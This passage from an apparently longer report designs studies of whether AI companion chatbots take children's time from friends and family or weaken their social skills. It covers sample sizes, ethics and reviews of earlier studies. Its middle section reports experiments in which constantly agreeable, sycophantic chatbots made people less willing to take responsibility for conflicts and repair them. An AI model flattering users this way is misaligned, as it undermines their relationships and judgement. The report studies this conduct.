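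Randomising whole classes increases the number because classmates have similar lives. They have the same homework and often the same football practice, so a 25th pupil adds less information than a child from another school. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that lies between classes. If it is 0.05 and each class has 25 pupils, researchers must multiply the sample by:

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

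That makes about 2,800 children, or 112 classes, in each group.

A study that only encourages children to change their use needs an even larger sample. If the encouragement works on only 40% of individually randomised children, a 10-minute loss among those children becomes an average loss of 4 minutes across the whole group, and the study needs 1,270 ÷ 0.4², or about 7,900, children in each group.

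Better measurement can bring these numbers down a long way. Suppose half the variance in time with people comes from lasting differences between children and half from ordinary variation between one day and the next. Averaging four diary days cuts the second half to a quarter of its size. If researchers also collect four days before the trial, they can adjust for most of the lasting differences:

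| Study | Children in each group |
|---|---|
| One diary day, individual randomisation, everyone complies | 1,270 |
| The same, with whole classes of 25 | 2,800 |
| Encouragement that changes use in 40%, individual randomisation | 7,900 |
| Encouragement of whole classes | 17,500 |
| Individual randomisation, everyone complies, four diary days | 790 |
| The same, with four more diary days beforehand | 290 |

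The last figure is optimistic, because children's usual habits can change during a trial. Even so, a research team with a fixed budget should probably pay for more diary days before it recruits more schools.

Whom a study recruits matters even more. At a displacement ratio of 0.25, a child has to give up 40 minutes of companion use to gain 10 minutes with people. We estimated that the average American teenager spends about 12 minutes a day with companions, so giving them up entirely would add only 3 minutes with people. Detecting that with one diary day per teenager would take about 14,000 teenagers in each group. A trial that recruits from classrooms without selecting for heavy use will therefore probably find no effect, even if companions take a lot of time from the few who use them heavily.

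### How long, and for whom?

A trial should last at least a school term, with some measurements taken after a year. Children may use a new companion far more in the first month than later, as they did with new televisions, so a short trial that gives them one could exaggerate the loss of time with friends and family. It could also miss losses that build up slowly. In a trial that takes companions away, two weeks may be enough for a girl to resume her bedtime talks with her mother but not to rejoin a group of friends that now goes swimming without her.

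In long trials, the groups become more alike over time, because some children on the waiting list start using companions early and some who stopped start again. Researchers should therefore log use throughout and analyse all children in the group to which they were assigned, even if they didn't comply. Leaving out the non-compliers would undo the randomisation, since they are probably the children most attached to companions.

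Effects may differ between lonely and sociable children, but a study needs many more children to find out. To detect a 10-minute loss among the fifth of children with the fewest friends, researchers need 1,270 of those children in each group, which means 6,350 in each group if they recruit a general sample. To test whether the lonelier half loses 10 minutes more than the other half, they need about 5,100 in each group, four times the original number. Recruiting extra lonely children from the start would be cheaper. Researchers should also name one or two such comparisons in advance, because a team that tries twenty will probably find a difference by chance.

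### Assigning companions to minors

It is hard to defend giving a child a companion to see whether she loses her friends. Partly because of ethical constraints, studies typically give young people set tasks or prototypes, as Blake and colleagues point out. Such studies show little about what children do on their own. Even before the 2025 restriction, Character.AI's terms required users to be at least 13, or 16 in Europe.

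An access trial would be easier to justify if it changed only when families got a companion. Researchers could recruit families who had already decided to get one, as Weis and Cerankosky did with consoles, and pay some of them to wait. Nobody would get a companion because of the study. Unlike Weis and Cerankosky, the researchers should tell parents what they are testing so that parents can weigh the risk.

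Taking a companion away from a child doesn't expose them to something new, but it could still harm them. Before the Character.AI cut-off, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that losing the chatbots might put some young users at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, told Fortune that it had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. These expert warnings don't show how often such harm happens. But Namvarpour and colleagues also found posts that described restrictions as losing a way to cope, and they argue for technical and emotional support for people who leave.

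A withdrawal trial should therefore reduce use gradually, let participants resume at any time, and include regular conversations with a trained person. Researchers would have to exclude teenagers at high risk and offer them help instead, so the trial couldn't show what happens to the most dependent users. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group is doing badly.

Parental consent is another difficulty, because researchers who insist on it will lose many of the children who now confide in a companion instead of a parent. A girl who tells a companion about her father's drinking, for example, can't easily ask him to sign a form about it. Some ethics committees let older teenagers consent for themselves when a study carries little risk, which might cover a diary study but probably not one that takes the companion away.

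Collecting minutes of use instead of messages protects privacy, but nobody on the research team would see a message about suicide. The regular conversations would therefore have to cover suicide, and teenagers should know beforehand what researchers would pass on to an adult.

### A twelve-week trial

A good first study would recruit 14- to 17-year-olds whose phone logs show at least 45 minutes a day with companions across all apps. It would take only one teenager from each friendship group, so that nobody had a close friend in the other half of the trial. Everybody would keep a diary on two school days and two weekend days. Researchers would then randomly choose half of them to cut their companion use to ten minutes a day over two weeks, with the help of a blocking tool and somebody to talk to, and to stay at that level for ten more weeks. The others would carry on as usual and earn the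 same money for their diaries.

With four diary days before and four at the end, the trial would need about 290 in each group if everyone complied. If the help worked for 70% of them and a fifth of each group dropped out, it would need:

290 ÷ 0.7² ÷ 0.8 ≈ 740

So the whole trial would take about 1,480 teenagers. Suppose that those who cut down do so by 40 minutes a day. The estimate of how much time they gain with people would have a margin of error of about 7 minutes either way, and researchers could agree before they start how to read it:

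| Minutes a day gained with friends and family | 95% confidence interval | Displacement ratio | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 to 19 | 0.30 | Companions were taking time from people |
| 5 | −2 to 12 | 0.13 | Undecided; a larger trial is needed |
| 1 | −6 to 8 | 0.03 | Any loss that comes back within twelve weeks is probably under 10 minutes |
| −9 | −16 to −2 | −0.23 | Companions were increasing contact with people |

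If companions took no time from friends and family, a trial of this size would have only about a 60% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that rules out both a loss and a gain of 10 minutes. None of these interpretations of the results would hold if the logs showed that the teenagers had switched to another chatbot, because their companion use would not have fallen.

Friends' reports would help to check a reported gain of 12 minutes. If neither the teenagers' friends nor their families had noticed a difference, the participants were most likely writing down what they thought the researchers wanted. A gain of 1 minute wouldn't rule out displacement, because the teenagers might have lost friends a year earlier through using companions and been unable to go back to them. Only a study that began before the children had companions could show whether that had happened.

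## Which studies could show an effect on social skills?

To show that AI companions affect children's social skills, researchers would have to watch children interact with another person, then repeat the test months later. The people scoring the test shouldn't know which children had used a companion. No published study of minors seems to have done all this.

A study needs to measure children's social skills, not just their time with friends and family, because either can decline without the other.

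Social skills also change slowly. Suppose a girl has ten disagreements a week with other people, and her AI companion leads her to avoid one of them each week. She would miss 40 over a 40-week school year, but only four during a four-week trial. Because she has had years of disagreements already, researchers are unlikely to notice any difference after she misses four.

### How a companion could build or weaken skills

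Companions could give children practice and confidence, and some teenagers do rehearse difficult conversations with them. But practice seems to help much more with feedback. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI that played a person in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. Each adult had three conversations of about four minutes. Of those who only practised, 2.9% clearly improved, compared with 21.6% of those who also got feedback from an AI coach between conversations.

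A teenager on an ordinary companion app is more like the adults who got no feedback, because a companion rarely tells her when she keeps turning the conversation back to herself. But three short conversations are very little practice, and months of practice might have more effect.

A companion could also weaken social skills by giving a child fewer disagreements to settle. For example, a girl might complain to it about a friend instead of talking to the friend. Myra Cheng, who studies agreeable chatbots, worries that social skills will suffer because AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people" (Stanford, 2026).

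An AI's constant agreement may have its own effect on social skills. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which one conversation with an agreeable AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. An earlier version of the paper (2025) suggests this was because the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. But when Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people, those who had talked to an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less than those who had talked to a neutral one.

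A companion could also change what children expect of their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after talking to an agreeable chatbot, adults expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. In the three-week experiment, users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but spent about as much time with other people. So a chatbot's style can affect how people feel about their friends without affecting how much they see them. (Any time that both groups lost by using a chatbot would cancel out.)

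None of these experiments with agreeable chatbots measured social skills. A man may know how to apologise to his brother but not want to.

### Five days at camp without screens

*Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills* (Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues, 2014) tested whether children got better at reading emotions when they spent five days together without phones, computers or television. The 51 campers were sixth-graders, mostly aged 11 or 12, from a public school in California. The comparison group was 54 sixth-graders from the school's next class, who had a normal week of lessons and went to the camp later. The school sent whole year groups, so the campers hadn't chosen to give up their screens.

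The children named the emotions in 48 photographs of faces on Monday and again on Friday. The campers' average number of errors fell from 14.0 to 9.4, while the comparison group's fell from 12.2 to 9.8, probably because they had seen the test before. The campers' errors fell by about two more, mainly because they had started with more errors, and the two groups finished almost level. The campers took the first test straight after getting off the school bus, which may have made them do worse than children in their usual classrooms.

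The children also watched filmed scenes with the words removed and described what the characters felt. On this test the campers did overtake the comparison group, rising from 26% to 31% of the possible marks while the comparison group stayed at 28%. The campers' gain is about two marks, the amount a child earned for identifying one emotion correctly.

The campers didn't only give up screens. They also shared cabins, went on hikes and built shelters with their classmates, and any of this could have improved their scores. Two invented explanations for the faces result show the problem:

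| Week | Fewer errors if company causes the gain | Fewer errors if losing screens causes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| School with screens (tested) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| School without screens | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Camp with screens | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Camp without screens (tested) | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The rows the researchers tested are the same under both explanations. Uhls and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the group, nature and going without screens, though they think face-to-face time mattered most. They considered using a camp with screens for comparison, but decided that children who sign up for a technology camp would be too different. A school could avoid that problem by sending all its classes to the same camp and randomly choosing which classes could keep their phones.

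If company did cause the gain, the result is still relevant to AI companions, because it would mean that more time with other people helps children read emotions. But camp added whole days with classmates, and a child who uses a companion for half an hour in the evening loses far less time with other people. The researchers also didn't test the children again after they went home, so the improvement may not have lasted.

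### Teachers' ratings twelve years apart

If screens were making children worse at dealing with people, each generation should have weaker social skills than the last. *Kids These Days* (Downey and Gibbs, 2020) compared children from two large American studies, one following children who started kindergarten in 1998 and the other following those who started in 2010. Teachers and parents didn't rate the later children's social skills as any worse. Gibbs says the ratings even rose slightly, according to BYU's *Is too much screen time for kids making it harder to talk*.

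A decline could still have escaped notice if teachers judge children against their classmates. Suppose a teacher gives a typical pupil 3 out of 4 for getting on with others. If all the children in her school gradually get worse at taking turns, she may still give the typical pupil a 3. Research on rating scales faces the same difficulty, because a scale's published norms become obsolete when the general level of skill changes. For this reason, *Kids these days and kids those days*, by Frye, Anthony and colleagues, examined perceptions of children's social skills from 1988 to 2007.

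Downey and Gibbs also compared children within each generation, which largely avoids this problem because the same standards applied to all of them. Children with heavy screen exposure developed much like those with little. This comparison could still miss a group effect, in which heavy users make the playground a worse place for everybody to learn.

The exception was children who went online for games or social networking many times a day, who had lower social skills. Going online so often may have weakened their skills, or they may have gone online because they already found other children difficult, as the Norwegian study of gaming suggests. The average could hide a real loss among a small group.

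Other changes between 1998 and 2010 could also have offset any harm from screens. If schools had begun to spend more time teaching children to cooperate, for example, social skills could have stayed level even if screens were harming them. The later children had reached fifth grade by 2016, well before today's AI companions existed, so their ratings can't show the effects of companions.

### Confidence without skill

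A trial in China found that Replika made lonely students more confident with people, but it didn't test whether their social skills improved. Hedrih (2025) describes the trial in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for talking to Replika, which included sharing their feelings and having deep conversations. The other had access to ordinary support, such as counselling and mental health events.

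After one, three and five months, the Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious than the other group. It also had higher social self-efficacy, or belief in one's ability to handle social situations. Lu and Guo concluded that such chatbots can "enhance social skills". But the students reported their own loneliness, and believing they could handle social situations doesn't show that they could. They probably also knew which treatment the researchers hoped would work.

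People can be very poor judges of how well they deal with others. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 87% of participants said they had shown their partner understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the AI scorers judged that only 9% had done so effectively. The 9% depends on how strict the scorers were. More importantly, participants who gave themselves higher marks for understanding didn't get higher scores, and neither did adults who thought of themselves as empathetic.

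Confidence can still help a child make friends, but a questionnaire about confidence would record an improvement whether or not it did. A shy girl may know how to join a conversation but be too frightened to try, so if Replika makes her less anxious, she could make friends without learning anything new. A boy who interrupts everyone could also become more confident because his companion never objects, but his classmates would like him no better.

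### Choosing a measure

Researchers have several ways to measure social skill, and they differ in how easily the person scoring a child can be kept unaware of the child's group:

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness | Can the scorer be unaware of the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ratings | Behaviour over weeks in class | Reward obedience as well as skill | Often, unless the school runs the trial |
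| Parent ratings | Behaviour at home | Parents rarely see quarrels at school | Rarely, since parents usually give consent |
| Classmates' nominations | Whom other children like or turn to | Reputations change slowly | Partly, because friends may know |
| Emotion-reading tests | Whether a child recognises feelings | A child may notice anger and still not know what to do | Yes, with a fixed answer key |
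| Observed conflict with a real peer | What a child actually does | Costly, and one afternoon may not be typical | Yes, if raters see only the recording |

Teacher ratings are inexpensive to collect and contain useful information. Popular Science's *Kindergarteners Who Share May Be Successful in the Long Run* describes a study that followed children from kindergarten to age 25. Each extra point on a five-level scale of social skills, such as sharing and resolving problems with peers, went with a 46% higher chance of having a full-time job at 25. The ratings were therefore more than random noise, though this doesn't show that the skills led to the jobs.

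As in the Norwegian study, though, the ratings also partly reflect classroom behaviour. In *Socioeconomic, Ethnic, Racial, and Gender Gaps in Children's Social/Behavioral Skills* (2019), Downey, Workman and von Hippel used teacher ratings from the 2010 kindergarten study to measure "good citizenship in the classroom". The ratings of interpersonal skills were quite consistent, with a reliability of 0.86 in the first autumn (1 would mean no random error), according to the paper's supplement. But consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, since a teacher who dislikes a boy may mark him down on every question. Teachers also gave those first ratings only about six and a half weeks after school began.

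Observing children in a conflict comes closest to measuring the skills critics fear they will lose. Researchers could ask two children who don't know each other to agree on one film, after privately telling each to argue for a different one. Raters would then watch the recording and count how often each child asks what the other wants, offers a compromise or interrupts. Each child could also say whether they would like to work with the other again. A child may use all the right phrases and still be unpleasant company, and a partner is more likely to notice this than a rater with a checklist.

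### A trial over a school year

A credible trial could begin in September with 13- and 14-year-olds. Researchers would give them all the conflict task, then randomly assign each to one of three groups. One group would practise disagreements for 20 minutes a week with a companion that argues back and gives feedback. Another would practise the same disagreements with a classmate, using written advice. The third would have its usual lessons. Everyone would repeat the task after ten weeks and again in June, each time with a new topic and an unfamiliar partner from outside the trial.

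The group that practises with classmates matters because any practice might help. In *FaciliTrain* (2026), a pilot study of an AI system for learning to lead group discussions, people who practised alone learned about as much technique as people who got AI feedback. Without the group that practised alone, the researchers might have credited the AI with the whole gain. But a small pilot can miss a real difference, and feedback did matter in Kumar's experiment.

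Comparing the companion with a classmate also makes the trial relevant to displacement. Suppose the companion group did better than the group with usual lessons but worse than the group with classmates. Companions would then be useful for a child with nobody to practise with, but a poor replacement for practising with a friend.

To show an effect on social skills, a study must end by testing participants with a person, on a task that none of them has practised. Kumar and colleagues tested people only with AI partners, and their coach gave advice on the same behaviours that the scores measured. Independent human raters generally preferred the conversations with higher scores, so participants weren't just learning how to get high scores from the AI. But writing comforting messages to a chatbot that plays a grieving person is still very different from comforting a friend who is crying.

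*Rehearsal* (2023) is a better model. Its 40 participants either practised conflicts with an AI or studied lecture material on the same theory of conflict resolution. Each then had a real conflict, without help, with someone working for the researchers. Those who had practised with the AI used 67% fewer competitive strategies, which escalate a conflict, and twice as many cooperative ones. These figures are imprecise because the study was so small, and a trial with teenagers would need many more participants.

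The June test matters because a teenager may remember a phrase from training for a week and never use it again. By then, classmates could also say whom they would choose to sit with on a trip. If the study continued into the following autumn, the pupils' new teachers could rate their social skills without knowing which group each had been in.

Such a trial would show whether a companion built for practice can teach social skills, but not whether ordinary companions weaken them. Few people seem to use companions mainly to practice social skills. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, only 4 of 59 Replika users said they had wanted to improve their social skills or learn about themselves. To test for harm, researchers could add the conflict task to a trial that helps heavy users cut down. That trial could still miss the harm, because lost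 skills, like lost friendships, might not come back within a few months.

### Following children for years

Researchers can't randomly assign children to years of heavy companion use, so evidence about long-term harm will mostly have to come from observing children. Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, show how to do such observation more carefully. They studied language, not social skills, in 296 Australian children. They used LENA recordings to count each child's conversational turns with adults every six months from the age of six months to four years, and the children took a language test at three and four. The study therefore didn't rely on parents to remember how much they talked or to judge how well their child spoke.

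The main difficulty is that companion use and friendships can affect each other over time. A girl who uses a companion at 11 might have fewer friends by 12 as a result, and having few friends might lead her to use it more at 13. If researchers ignore her friendships, they may blame the companion for the effects of loneliness. If they compare only children who had the same number of friends at 12, they miss the harm that companion use at 11 did to those friendships.

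Brushe and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem by weighting children instead. Each child counts in proportion to how unusual their behaviour was for someone in their circumstances. In this invented example, companion use has no effect on skill:

| Friends at 12 | Companion at 13 | Children | Weight | Weighted number | Skill at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Yes | 80 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 40 |
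| Few | No | 20 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 40 |
| Many | Yes | 20 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 60 |
| Many | No | 80 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 60 |

Before weighting, companion users average 44 for social skills and non-users average 56, so companions look harmful. Weighting the children so that half of each group has few friends brings both averages to 50. Researchers repeat the weighting at each age. They don't hold friendships constant, so the estimated effect still includes any change in skills that comes from losing friends through earlier companion use.

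Brushe and colleagues then estimated the average score at age four if all the children had always had a certain level of conversation. It was 97.2 at the 5th percentile of conversation, 102.2 at the median and 111.4 at the 95th percentile, on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Moving from the median to the 25th percentile meant about 185 fewer conversational turns a day, averaged over the eight recordings, and lowered the estimated average by only 2.2 points. The team's earlier study linked average screen time at age three to a similar reduction, 194 turns a day. If social skills respond as weakly to lost practice, researchers will need to follow many children for years to see a change.

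The published margins of error, of less than half a point, look much too small. Scores at four varied between children with a standard deviation of 12.1, so even a simple average for 296 children would have a margin of about 1.4 points:

1.96 × 12.1 ÷ √296 ≈ 1.4

More than half the families also had some missing data, which the researchers filled in statistically.

A similar study of AI companions could log children's use on all their devices every six months from age 10, and give them the conflict task at 12, 14 and 16. It would also need to record anything that affects both companion use and skill, including earlier skill, friendships, loneliness and trouble at home. Weighting can't correct for anything the study fails to measure well, such as shyness. The method also needs both users and non-users among every kind of child. If every child without friends had a companion, for example, researchers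 would have no similar non-users to compare them with.
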